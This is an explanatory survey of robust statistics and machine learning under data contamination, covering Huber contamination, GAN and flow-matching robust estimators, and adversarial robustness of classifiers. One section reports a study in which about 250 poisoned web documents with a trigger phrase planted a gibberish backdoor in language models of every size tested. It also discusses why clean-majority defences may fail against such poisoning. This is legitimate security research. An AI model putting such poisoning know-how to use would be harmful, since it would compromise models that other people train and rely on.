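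Suppose we fit a normal distribution to five thermometer readings, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 10, and allow any weighting that gives no reading more than a quarter of the total weight. The pessimistic fit uses the weighting with the highest loss, which puts a quarter on each of the four readings that fit worst and leaves out the 1. The optimistic fit uses the weighting with the lowest loss, which leaves out the 10.

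| Fit | Mean | Standard deviation | Average NLL of the other four readings | NLL of the reading of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust statistics | 0 | 0.71 | 1.07 | 100.6 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2 | 4.05 | 2.45 | 4.27 |
| DRO | 2.25 | 4.49 | 2.56 | 3.91 |

If the 10 was a glitch, the robust fit is by far the best of the three. If it came from a real condition that will become more common, the robust fit does very badly and the DRO fit is the best. We cannot tell which is true from the five readings alone.

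Larger sets push the two fits further apart. If a single reading can have up to half the weight, the pessimistic fit puts all the weight on −1 and 10, and its mean moves to 4.5. The optimistic fit puts all the weight on the two zeros, so its variance shrinks to zero and the likelihood grows without limit. The rectification set therefore needs restrictions. In a theorem on estimating a mean, Blanchet and colleagues limit the set to "resilient" distributions, whose mean barely moves when a small part of the mass is removed. For data with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the error of the optimistic estimate then has the best possible dependence on the contaminated share, the dimension and the sample size.

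Some optimistic reweightings reproduce familiar estimators. Blanchet and colleagues describe one in which the weights ω_i of n readings must satisfy Σ 1/ω_i = n² but need not sum to 1. If d_i is the distance of reading i from a candidate centre m, the weights that minimise Σ ω_i d_i² are proportional to 1/d_i, and the minimum is (Σ d_i)²/n². The best m therefore has the smallest total distance to the readings, which makes it the median.

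### How much the adversary may corrupt

The standard model of corruption is Huber contamination, in which the observed data follow

P_obs = (1 − ε)P + εH

In Huber's contamination model, the data come from (1 − ε)P + εH, where P is the clean distribution, H is an unknown distribution chosen by the adversary, and ε is the contaminated share. This adversary can add bad points but cannot choose which clean points to remove. Blanchet and colleagues describe two stronger adversaries. One may pick any distribution within total variation distance ε of P, and so may also remove mass from chosen places. The other inspects the sample and replaces up to εn of its n points. Some work instead limits the Wasserstein distance, which lets the adversary move every point slightly.

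An adversary who can remove clean points as well as add bad ones can shift the median further. Suppose that clean readings follow N(0, 1), the sample is unlimited and ε is 5%. If a Huber adversary places all the bad readings at a huge positive value, the median rises to 0.066. An adversary who can also delete the lowest 5% of readings raises it to 0.126. Both adversaries can move the mean as far as they like. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted points that can move it arbitrarily far, which is 1/n for the mean of n readings and about a half for the median.

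Suppose the clean distribution is either N(−0.066, 1) or N(0.066, 1). These are so close that a Huber adversary who contributes 5% of the data can make the observed distributions identical, so any estimate of the mean is off by at least 0.066 in one of the two cases. Unlike sampling error, this error does not shrink with more data.

### What contamination does to maximum likelihood

Log loss has no upper limit, so a few distant points can make a model trained by maximum likelihood fit thousands of ordinary points badly. If 5% of the points are at 100 and the rest are centred on 0, the fitted mean of a normal model is 5.

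A very flexible model fails differently, because it can learn the contaminated mixture itself. The density of the mixture is at least (1 − ε) times the clean density everywhere, so

KL(P ‖ P_obs) ≤ −log(1 − ε)

With ε = 5%, the regret on clean data is at most 0.074 bits per input, wherever the bad points lie, so the problem would barely show in the average score on clean test data.

The corrupted data does more harm to the model's other uses. About 5% of its generated samples would come from H, and an anomaly detector would accept the planted anomalies. Suppose an attacker contributes 1% of the training pictures, all of one abnormal kind and about as varied as ordinary ones. The model's NLL for this kind of picture is then at most log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits higher than if it had trained only on such pictures. For a CIFAR-10 picture that is 0.002 bits per dimension, far too small a difference for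 a likelihood threshold to detect.

### Robust estimation with GANs

Total variation is a measure of fit that is less sensitive to corrupted points. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so Huber contamination changes it by at most ε, however extreme the bad points are. If a model Q is at least as close to P_obs as the clean distribution P is, then Q is within 2ε of P by the triangle inequality. For a normal distribution with known variance 1 and ε = 5%, the error in the mean is at most 0.25.

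A finite sample consists of point masses, so its total variation distance from any continuous model is always the maximum. Practical methods therefore compare the sample and the model on only some events. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets*, show that this idea connects GANs with classical robust estimators. Their framework gives maximum likelihood if the divergence is KL. It gives Tukey's median if the divergence is total variation, the model is normal, and the events are those that distinguish the model from a slightly shifted copy.

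To find Tukey's median, draw a plane through a candidate centre and count the share of points on one side. The depth of the candidate is the smallest share over all planes and sides, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. For normal data with identity covariance in p dimensions, its squared error is of order

max(p/n, ε²)

which is the best possible rate. Taking the median of each coordinate separately is worse. With p = 100, unlimited data and ε = 5%, the adversary can shift every coordinate's median by 0.066, a total distance of 0.66. The drawback of Tukey's median is computation, since even approximate algorithms take time exponential in p.

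A GAN replaces the search over planes with a trained discriminator. Gao and colleagues show that the discriminator needs at least one hidden layer. Without one, it can compare only weighted sums of the coordinates, so the generator only has to match the sample mean, which includes the outliers. Hidden units with bounded outputs limit each point's influence.

For example, the bounded feature 1/(1 + e^(−(x − m))) has an average of 1/2 under N(m, 1). Its average over the five readings is also 1/2 when m = 0.57, so 0.57 is the estimate of m. Moving the outlier from 10 to 1,000 leaves this estimate at 0.57 but raises the sample mean from 2 to 200.

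Gao and colleagues prove that GANs with suitable discriminators reach the optimal rate for normal data, using either total variation or the standard GAN loss. Their result extends to elliptical distributions, including the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. *Generative Adversarial Nets for Robust Scatter Estimation* (2019) modifies the networks to estimate covariance matrices. *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models* (2021) notes that the best possible error for covariance matrices is also of order ε + √(p/n).

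*Robust Estimation for Nonparametric Families via Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, 2022) drops the assumption that the clean distribution has a known shape. It requires only a limit on that distribution's tails, such as a bounded variance, and allows the stronger total variation adversary. Its discriminators compare averages of smoothed threshold functions, which networks with sigmoid units can easily represent. The method estimates means, second moments and linear regressions.

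Weaker assumptions about the clean data raise the unavoidable error. A distribution with 99% of its mass at 0 and 1% at 10 has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99. If up to 1% of the data may be corrupted, there is no way to tell whether the tens are real, so the true mean could be 0.1 or 0. When only the variance is bounded, the unavoidable error is of order √ε, where ε is the corrupted fraction, compared with order ε for normal data.

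### Rates for a whole density

These GAN results concern a few parameters. Uppal, Singh and Póczos (2020), in *Robust Density Estimation under Besov IPMs*, ask how well one can estimate an entire density from Huber-contaminated data. They measure error with integral probability metrics (IPMs), which compare averages of test functions, and assume that the clean density has smoothness σ, roughly the number of bounded derivatives. For total variation in D dimensions, the best worst-case error is of order

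n^(−σ/(2σ + D)) + ε

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the error with clean data, and contamination simply adds ε. The same holds for W1, with a different first term, because the bad points must lie in a bounded region.

Contamination does more harm to estimates of the density at a single point. For one-dimensional data, Uppal and colleagues cite an earlier result in which contamination adds ε^(σ/(σ + 1)) to the error. With σ = 1, the density's slope is bounded, so a bump of width w can have a height of about w and a mass of about w². An adversary who controls 1% of the data can therefore add a bump about 0.1 high that looks like part of a legitimate density.

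The next table applies these rates to a million one-dimensional data points with σ = 1. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the numbers are only orders of magnitude.

| Measure of error | Error with clean data | Added by contamination | Outliers before they dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | ε | 10,000 |
| W1 | 0.001 | ε | 1,000 |
| Density at one point | 0.01 | √ε | 100 |

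The last row, where corruption adds the most error of the three, applies to an anomaly detector that scores inputs by their density. If the adversary's density has an upper limit, however, the added error falls to order ε for all the whole-density losses that Uppal and colleagues study. Requiring that density to be smooth as well does not reduce the error further.

In high dimensions, contamination may matter less than the error from limited data. With ten dimensions instead of one, an estimate from a million clean points has a total variation error of order 0.3, so a few per cent of bad data would add little.

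A standard estimator attains many of these rates. It represents the density as a sum of wavelets, which are small localised waves, and drops terms too small to distinguish from noise. For arbitrary outliers, Uppal and colleagues only rescale the result by 1/(1 − ε). As with several kinds of distribution shift, a good ordinary fit is already close to optimal in the worst case.

Uppal and colleagues extend the result to GANs. If the test functions are smooth enough and the networks large enough, some GAN has an error of at most the sum of the clean rate, ε and a small approximation error. The theorem does not cover GANs as people usually train them, because it assumes perfect optimisation and a GAN that learns from a wavelet-smoothed version of the data instead of the raw sample. The GAN also need not remove the contamination to meet this bound, since a model that faithfully reproduced every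 outlier would also be within ε of the clean distribution in total variation.

### Flow matching without the square

Flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion models, also reproduces contamination faithfully. Training draws a noise vector x₀ and a training picture x₁ and connects them by a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

A network v(x_t, t) learns the velocity x₁ − x₀ by minimising the squared error. Many lines from noise to pictures pass close to any given point, and the velocity that minimises the squared error there is the mean of their velocities. To generate a picture, the model starts from noise and follows the learned velocities. If these are exact, the generated pictures follow the training distribution, including its bad pictures.

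Heilmann and Ochs (2026), in *Euclidean Distance-based Flow Matching*, remove the square and minimise

E‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖

The best velocity is then the conditional geometric median, the vector with the smallest average distance to the velocities of the lines through that point. If 90% of these velocities are 0 and 10% are 10, their mean is 1 and their median is 0. The effect of bad data on the median depends on the share of bad lines at each point and time, not on the overall share ε. Heilmann and Ochs show that while this local share stays below a half, the change in the median has a limit that does not depend on how far away the bad data lie.

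The effect on generated samples is easy to calculate if the clean data all equal 0 and the bad data all equal b. With the unsquared loss, each path heads for whichever of the two points is more probable given its current position. If η is a standard normal variable, the share of paths that end at b is

P( η > √(2 log((1 − ε)/ε)) )

For ε = 10% this is 1.8% for any b, compared with 10% for the squared loss. Heilmann and Ochs prove that whenever ε is below a half in this two-point setting, the generated distribution is closer to the clean distribution in W1 distance than the training data are. They prove a similar improvement for bounded clean data when all the bad data lie at one point far enough away.

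By the same calculation, the model would almost stop generating the 10% at b even if they were a rare but genuine kind of data. Without the square, the model is no longer guaranteed to reproduce its training distribution, even when the data are clean. The two losses give the same velocities when the training data follow a normal distribution.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the change did no visible harm on clean data. The FID (lower is better) was 3.50 without the square and 3.70 with it. The next table shows the results when 5% or 15% of the training images were corrupted. Each value measures distance from clean images, averaged over three training runs.

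| Contamination | Squared, 5% | Unsquared, 5% | Squared, 15% | Unsquared, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures replaced by random noise | 9.69 | 6.82 | 29.73 | 19.40 |
| Added Gaussian noise | 3.79 | 3.51 | 6.72 | 5.31 |
| Random black or white pixels | 4.45 | 3.92 | 9.44 | 6.65 |
| A patch of noise | 3.98 | 3.68 | 5.49 | 4.70 |
| Inverted brightness | 3.96 | 3.66 | 6.06 | 5.52 |
| Gaussian blur | 4.58 | 5.09 | 8.84 | 11.85 |
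| Motion blur | 4.45 | 4.71 | 8.48 | 10.40 |

The unsquared loss was better for five kinds of contamination and worse for both kinds of blur. Heilmann and Ochs suspect that blurred pictures are too close to ordinary ones for the median to help. Even where the unsquared loss helped, much of the damage often remained. When noise replaced 15% of the pictures, the FID was still more than five times its value with clean data.

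### Discounting pictures with large errors

Removing the square reduces the influence of large errors, much as the weights proportional to 1/d_i did for the median. *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour, 2026) reduces their influence more strongly. It keeps the squared loss but multiplies it by a weight between 0 and 1 for each training picture.

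If corruption changes a picture from x₁ to x₁ + Δ, the target velocity along the straight line changes by Δ and the point x_t moves by tΔ. Bad pictures therefore stand out more at later times. The method samples late times more often, keeps a running average of each picture's squared error, and lowers the weights of pictures with the highest averages. It needs no clean reference data and no description of the corruption. Training starts with equal weights so that the model can begin to fit the data before the method uses the errors to adjust the weights.

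Kurucu and colleagues corrupted 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The next table compares their method with ordinary flow matching, two standard robust losses, and DeepGUM, an earlier robust regression method that they adapted.

| Training | FID, Gaussian noise | FID, black or white pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on clean data | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Ordinary | 73.17 | 64.73 |
| Huber loss | 67.02 | 58.46 |
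| Absolute error | 24.56 | 15.82 |
| DeepGUM | 4.43 | 4.11 |
| Residual weights, sharp cut-off | 2.94 | 3.61 |
| Residual weights, gradual cut-off | 2.91 | 4.36 |

With Gaussian noise, the new weights nearly restored the model's clean performance. With black or white pixels, the result depended on the cut-off, and the gradual version was slightly worse than DeepGUM. The ordinary model did far worse here than in Heilmann and Ochs's tests, where 15% of pictures with Gaussian noise gave an FID of 6.72, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

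Kurucu and colleagues warn that the method may also give less weight to rare valid pictures and genuine fine detail, since both can have large errors. Bad pictures that are easy to fit may keep their full weight. CVaR would instead raise the weights where errors are large, on the assumption that they come from a neglected subpopulation.

### Protecting rare groups when some data are bad

Training data may be corrupted and the distribution may also shift later. One can handle both by discarding the share ε of points with the highest loss and applying DRO to the rest. In the thermometer example, suppose we discard one of the five readings, the 10, and let the pessimist give up to half the weight to any of the other four. The pessimist puts half on −1 and half on 1, so the fit is N(0, 1). This has the same mean as the robust fit, but its standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.71, which leaves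 some room for a future shift.

This combination cannot protect a genuine group whose share is at most ε. A set of high-loss points of that size could be entirely contamination, and the loss alone does not distinguish contamination from a genuine group. The modeller needs other information, such as a second thermometer, a record of where each document came from, or a list of groups.

For language models, the topics that Oren and colleagues used are one such list. An adversary who can reweight only whole topics cannot single out garbled sentences that occur in many topics. The protection would be weaker against someone who planted enough similar documents to form a separate topic.

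### Poisoned pretraining data

Language models train on text from public websites, where anyone can publish, so attackers can try to poison the training data. A poisoned model may have a backdoor, meaning it behaves normally until a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere studied how many documents a backdoor requires. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the training data, as Huber's model does. For a large model, even a tiny percentage is an impractical number of documents to poison.

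According to Anthropic, the team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each consisting of ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then random tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much, to separate the effect of data size from that of model size. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

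The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured success by how much the perplexity of the model's output rose when they added the trigger to 300 clean excerpts. A rise of more than 50 already meant clearly degraded text.

| Poisoned documents | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 | No reliable backdoor in any model |
| 250 | Backdoor at every size, with final rises from about 240 in the smallest model to over 400 in the others |
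| 500 | Backdoor at every size, with final rises between about 355 and 460 |

The attack's success depended on how many poisoned documents a model had seen, not on their share of the training data. The 250 poisoned documents were about 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 0.0035% for the smallest model. Although that share was over 20 times larger, the backdoor was no stronger in the smallest model.

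These results are consistent with the theory of Huber contamination, which limits average error. With ε = 0.00016%, a model that learned the contaminated distribution exactly would have almost no extra regret on clean text, and the poisoned models did behave normally without the trigger. But the attacker chooses the prompt and can include the trigger phrase. If the phrase occurs in 250 poisoned documents and five clean ones, 98% of the training examples containing it are poisoned. In flow matching too, the local share of bad data mattered more than the overall share.

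This may explain why the number stays nearly constant. A model needs enough examples of a rare phrase to learn what follows it, and more clean text without the phrase adds no competing examples. Defences that rely on a clean majority would probably struggle, because there is no clean majority in the text that follows the trigger. A filter that discards high-loss text might still catch this attack, since random tokens are very hard to predict, but it would have much more trouble finding fluent poisoned text.

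Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier work found harder to induce. The main results also come from models tested straight after pretraining, but an attacker would need a backdoor that survives later training and targeted defences. An attacker may also find it harder to get chosen documents into a training set than to write 250 of them.

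## What models trained without labels contribute to robust classifiers

Unsupervised learning may also help make classifiers robust. A classifier can use features that a network learned without labels, train on extra unlabelled images, or take its class probabilities from a generative model. In each case, any gain might come from the absence of labels, the wider range of data that unlabelled training allows, or the training objective.

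### Features learned without labels

Supervised training rewards a network only for predicting the label. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, recognising grass is enough, and the network may fail on a cow on a beach. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole image, including the cow. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, tested whether this requirement makes unsupervised features more robust.

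Researchers compared a supervised network with four kinds of autoencoder and three self-supervised methods, which train a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same picture. They then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier, or head, to its features.

Shi and colleagues' most extreme test joins an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 picture. In training, a zero always appears with a car and a one with a plane, so the digit alone predicts the label. In the shifted data the pairing is random, so the head has to recognise the vehicle. CdSprites works the same way with coloured shapes. The two realistic datasets are Camelyon17, which contains tissue scans from different hospitals, and FMoW, which contains satellite images from different continents. They also made versions of these with a controllable shift, by choosing training pictures so that their source predicts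 the label. At the maximum setting, it is as if every tumour came from one hospital and every healthy sample from another.

A head trained on the original data may rely on the digit even if the features also describe the vehicle. Shi and colleagues therefore retrained the heads on a small labelled sample of the shifted data. The table shows percentage accuracy on shifted data with the retrained head. Values in brackets are for the original head, calculated from the reported differences. FMoW figures are for the worst group.

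| Dataset | Self-supervised | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and vehicle, vehicle label | 86.1 (51.3) | 79.9 (50.6) | 51.5 (50.7) |
| CdSprites, shape label | 82.7 (33.4) | 52.5 (33.4) | 44.0 (33.3) |
| Camelyon17 | 89.8 (81.0) | 86.9 (55.2) | 86.8 (79.4) |
| FMoW | 29.6 (22.3) | 22.8 (15.5) | 35.6 (28.7) |
| Camelyon17, source predicts label | 80.9 (76.8) | 83.1 (65.1) | 73.4 (67.5) |
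| FMoW, source predicts label | 26.9 (19.7) | 18.3 (14.9) | 25.7 (20.4) |

With the original heads, every kind of network performs at chance on the two synthetic datasets. The unsupervised networks had learned to represent the vehicle, but using that representation required labelled examples in which digit and vehicle were unrelated. Their advantage therefore still depends on labels from the new distribution.

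On the realistic data the gaps are smaller and not always in the same direction. The supervised network is 6 points ahead of the self-supervised ones on the original FMoW. When the source predicts the label perfectly, it falls behind them by 1.2 points on FMoW and 7.5 on Camelyon17, though its Camelyon17 accuracy had a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs. (The text of the paper puts these gaps at 2 and 10 points, but its tables give the smaller values.)

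Shi and colleagues also emphasise that unsupervised networks lose less accuracy under a shift. On FMoW, the self-supervised networks dropped 9.1 points, from 38.7% to 29.6%, while the supervised network dropped 37.7 points, from 73.3% to 35.6%. The supervised network had much more accuracy to lose and was still more accurate after the shift.

### The training data behind CLIP's robustness

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures paired with captions instead of class labels. The contrastive loss trains CLIP to produce similar features for a picture and its caption, and different features for mismatched pairs. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP models lose about 6.

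Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy expected of an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary data. If models that score 75% on ImageNet typically score 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that scores 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points. Unlike the FMoW comparison above, this measure removes the effect of accuracy on ordinary data.

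Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures to isolate the effect of language. They trained one model on the pictures and text with CLIP's method and another on the same pictures with class labels. Both models followed roughly the same trend under distribution shift, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting training from OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

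The next experiment used the same kind of data but removed almost all the language. The data came from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training produces robust models. A network was first trained on the pictures alone with self-supervision, then fine-tuned on the 11% whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same set, and its effective robustness was similar.

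The contrastive objective did not explain the gain either. Several contrastive and related self-supervised methods had little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet pictures. Shi and colleagues found one of them, SimSiam, more robust than supervised learning. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of shift. Shi and colleagues planted a misleading cue in the training data and then supplied labelled examples without it. For natural shifts, such as sketches or unusual viewpoints, a self-supervised objective seems to help little if the training pictures are the same.

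Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied training distribution. Training set size affects accuracy, but earlier work found that models trained on random subsets of the same data have the same effective robustness. If so, training without class labels helps indirectly, by making it practical to use a wide range of pictures. However, their controlled models were much less accurate than OpenAI's, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls it an open question which difference between CLIP and ordinary models explains its robustness.

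### Adversarial training on unlabelled pictures

Data also matter for small perturbations. Adversarial training needs many more examples than ordinary training, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, asked whether the extra examples need labels. They start from a bound on the error rate under attack. With h(x) for the predicted class and ℓ for the 0-1 loss,

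error under attack ≤ E[ℓ(y, h(x))] + E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h(x), h(x + δ)) ]

The second term measures how often an attack can change the prediction. It contains no label y and is usually the larger term. The CIFAR-10 model of Madry and colleagues classifies 87% of clean images correctly but only 46% under attack, so ordinary mistakes account for 13 points of error and the attack adds 41.

Uesato and colleagues' unsupervised adversarial training reduces this second term in two ways. One penalises the KL divergence between the class probabilities at x and at the worst nearby point. The other trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures, uses it to guess labels for the rest, and then runs standard adversarial training with those labels. Combining the two gave the best results. Carmon and colleagues independently proposed nearly the same method as the second.

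| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures only (4,000 and 1,000) | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Same, plus unlabelled pictures (32,000 and 60,000) | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| Same, with true labels for all pictures | 55.5% | 86.2% |

The table shows accuracies under a 20-step attack. Uesato and colleagues state that their method captures over 95% of the improvement that labels would bring, but the shares calculated from the table are 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN. Elsewhere, Uesato and colleagues report 97.6% and 97.9%, which are close to the ratios of the final accuracies rather than of the improvements. The correction is small, and unlabelled pictures still did nearly as well as labelled ones.

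The guessed labels do not have to be very accurate. When the first classifier was wrong on 48% of pictures, the final model was 6.3 points more robust than the best model trained on labelled data alone. A wrong guess can still train the network to give the same answer for all pictures close to the original.

A theorem by Uesato and colleagues supports this in a simple case, where two classes have normal distributions centred at θ and −θ in d dimensions, with limited noise. One labelled example is enough for ordinary classification, but the number of examples needed for robust classification under an ℓ∞ budget ε grows roughly as ε²√d. The theorem shows that only one of these examples needs a label. The labelled example gives a rough direction for θ, which can be used to guess the class of each other point. Reversing the sign of the points assigned to the negative class and then averaging all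 the points gives a precise estimate of θ. The proof requires the ordinary task to be easy, because most of the first guesses have to be right.

The choice of unlabelled data greatly affected robust accuracy. With 32,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, an uncurated web collection, robust accuracy was 48.6%, 5.5 points lower than with unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. In a larger test that used all of CIFAR-10's labels and a stronger attack, it was 53.35% with 200,000 added web pictures but 48.99% with 500,000. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to pictures outside the ten classes. They had selected the web pictures with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's labels, so this part of the method relied on labels.

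Their best model reached 56.30%, compared with 52.58% for TRADES, the leading method without extra data. But the gain was only 0.77 points when the network was the same size as the one used for TRADES. The rest came with a much deeper network. Later work on adversarial training often uses extra pictures from a generative model instead of the web. By 2024, a model trained on pictures from a diffusion model had reached about 71%, a few points below the top RobustBench entry of July 2026.

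### Classifying with a generative model

A generative model can also do the classifying. If it gives a density q(x|y) for each class y and all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

q(y|x) = q(x|y) / Σ q(x|y′)

where the sum runs over all classes y′. Any error that affects every class's density by the same factor cancels. Even a model with large excess sensitivity could therefore classify reliably, as long as its errors are the same for every class.

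Small differences between the errors can still be decisive. At 3.4 bits per dimension, the total NLL of a CIFAR-10 image is about 10,400 bits. A perturbation that shifts the model's error by 10 bits, less than 0.1% of that total, in favour of one wrong class multiplies the odds of that class by about 1,000. A low regret does not rule out such an error.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that even a near-optimal generative classifier is not guaranteed to detect adversarially perturbed inputs. In their experiments, likelihood-based classifiers were robust on MNIST, but this robustness broke down completely on CIFAR-10.

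Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They give the diffusion model the noisy picture and a class y, and measure its average error L_y(x) in predicting the noise. Up to a small constant, −L_y(x) is a lower bound on log q(x|y), so they use

q(y|x) ≈ exp(−L_y(x)) / Σ exp(−L_y′(x))

Their theoretical argument concerns an "optimal" diffusion model, one with the lowest possible loss on a finite set of pictures. They derive its exact form. For class y, the score of an input x is

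−E[ w_t · ‖ Σ_i s_i (x − x_i) ‖² ]

The x_i are the stored pictures of class y, and s_i is the probability that the noisy version of x came from x_i. The weight w_t is larger when there is less noise. The classifier therefore tends to assign x to the class whose stored pictures are closest to it. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 100%.

This is weak support for the idea that accurate densities make robust classifiers, because the stored pictures include the test set. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 8/255 moves a picture by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, so its stored original is always close by and the classifier in effect looks up the answer. The classifier would be a very poor density model, since it would generate only copies of stored pictures.

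A real diffusion model did much worse, with 35.94% robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues then added likelihood maximisation, which takes five gradient steps before classification to make the input more typical, without regard to class. Together, the steps may change no pixel by more than 8/255. The next table gives percentage accuracies on 512 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The last column is for StAdv, an attack that slightly warps the picture.

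| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with diffusion-generated pictures | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| SBGC | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| JEM | 92.90 | 8.20 | 26.37 | 0.05 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| Likelihood maximisation, then ordinary classifier | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 |
| Likelihood maximisation, then diffusion classifier | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |

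SBGC also applies Bayes' rule to a score-based model, but it computes the likelihood by integration. It fails completely, so a model of the same general type can give a fragile classifier, depending on how one turns it into class probabilities. Against ℓ∞ attacks, most of the full method's robustness seems to come from likelihood maximisation, since an ordinary classifier reaches 71.68% with it. The diffusion classifier's clearest advantage is against attacks that adversarial training did not cover. With 512 images, each figure near 75% has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the lead over adversarial training in the ℓ∞ column is uncertain.

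### How much of the robustness came from randomness

An earlier defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 44.53% by using exact gradients and larger attack steps, and two other groups found around 46%.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) traces much of the overestimate to the random noise in the purifier. An attacker computes a perturbation against one draw of noise, but the defence then uses another. Perturbations computed for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, so one is a poor predictor of the other. The usual remedy, averaging the gradient over many draws, raised the correlation with the best attack to just 0.17.

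Liu and Wei removed the mismatch by using the same noise for the attack and the test. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%, compared with 59.3% when they averaged the gradients. On ImageNet, with half the perturbation budget, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

In this test, the attacker has information that a real one would lack, since a defender can draw fresh noise for every input. The 23.7% figure therefore measures the purifier's robustness without the help of randomness, and an attacker with one attempt would probably do less damage. Researchers still disagree about which figure to report.

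The remaining robustness comes from what the diffusion model has learned about the data. With the noise fixed, purification shrank the region around a picture from an average radius of 1.00 to 0.24, so the region is less likely to cross a decision boundary. Settings that shrank the region more also gave higher robust accuracy. The purified pictures were further from the clean originals than the attacked ones, so the defence does not work by restoring the original.

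For example, suppose the data are normally distributed, a picture and noise are mixed in equal parts as in the earlier denoising example, and an exact denoiser estimates the clean picture in one step. The denoiser halves a perturbation in a direction where the data have variance 1, but reduces one to about 1% of its size where the variance is 0.01. A good density model thus shrinks changes that are unusual for the data much more than changes that resemble natural variation.

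Liu and Wei tested purifiers rather than the diffusion classifier, but likelihood maximisation is itself a form of purification and uses a random time and random noise at each step. Chen and colleagues found that its gradients varied far less than DiffPure's. They could compute exact gradients only for a one-step version, whose robust accuracy of 69.53% was almost the same as under their approximate attack. They had to approximate the gradients for the five-step version, so its figure of 75.67% is less certain than the figures for adversarial training.

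### Training one network to classify and generate

JEM, a joint energy-based model, uses a single network for both tasks. A classifier produces a raw score f_y(x) for each class, and JEM treats these scores as an unnormalised joint density:

q(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Summing over the classes gives a density for x. The normalizing constant Z is impractical to compute, so training raises the density of real pictures and lowers the density of pictures sampled from the model. The sampling makes training unstable.

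Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the sampling with PGD in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*. They start from unrelated pictures, change them step by step to raise the density the model assigns them, and train the network to tell the results from real pictures. At the same time, they apply ordinary adversarial training with class labels. The table compares their models with ones trained by adversarial training alone. The robust accuracies are for ℓ2 attacks, with a budget of 0.5 on the CIFAR datasets and 3 on ImageNet.

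| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training only | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10, joint training | 91.86% | 75.66% | 9.07 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training only | 72.16% | 47.78% | 23.59 |
| CIFAR-100, joint training | 65.55% | 45.97% | 10.70 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training only | 62.83% | 34.44% | 15.97 |
| ImageNet, joint training | 57.88% | 34.84% | 6.64 |

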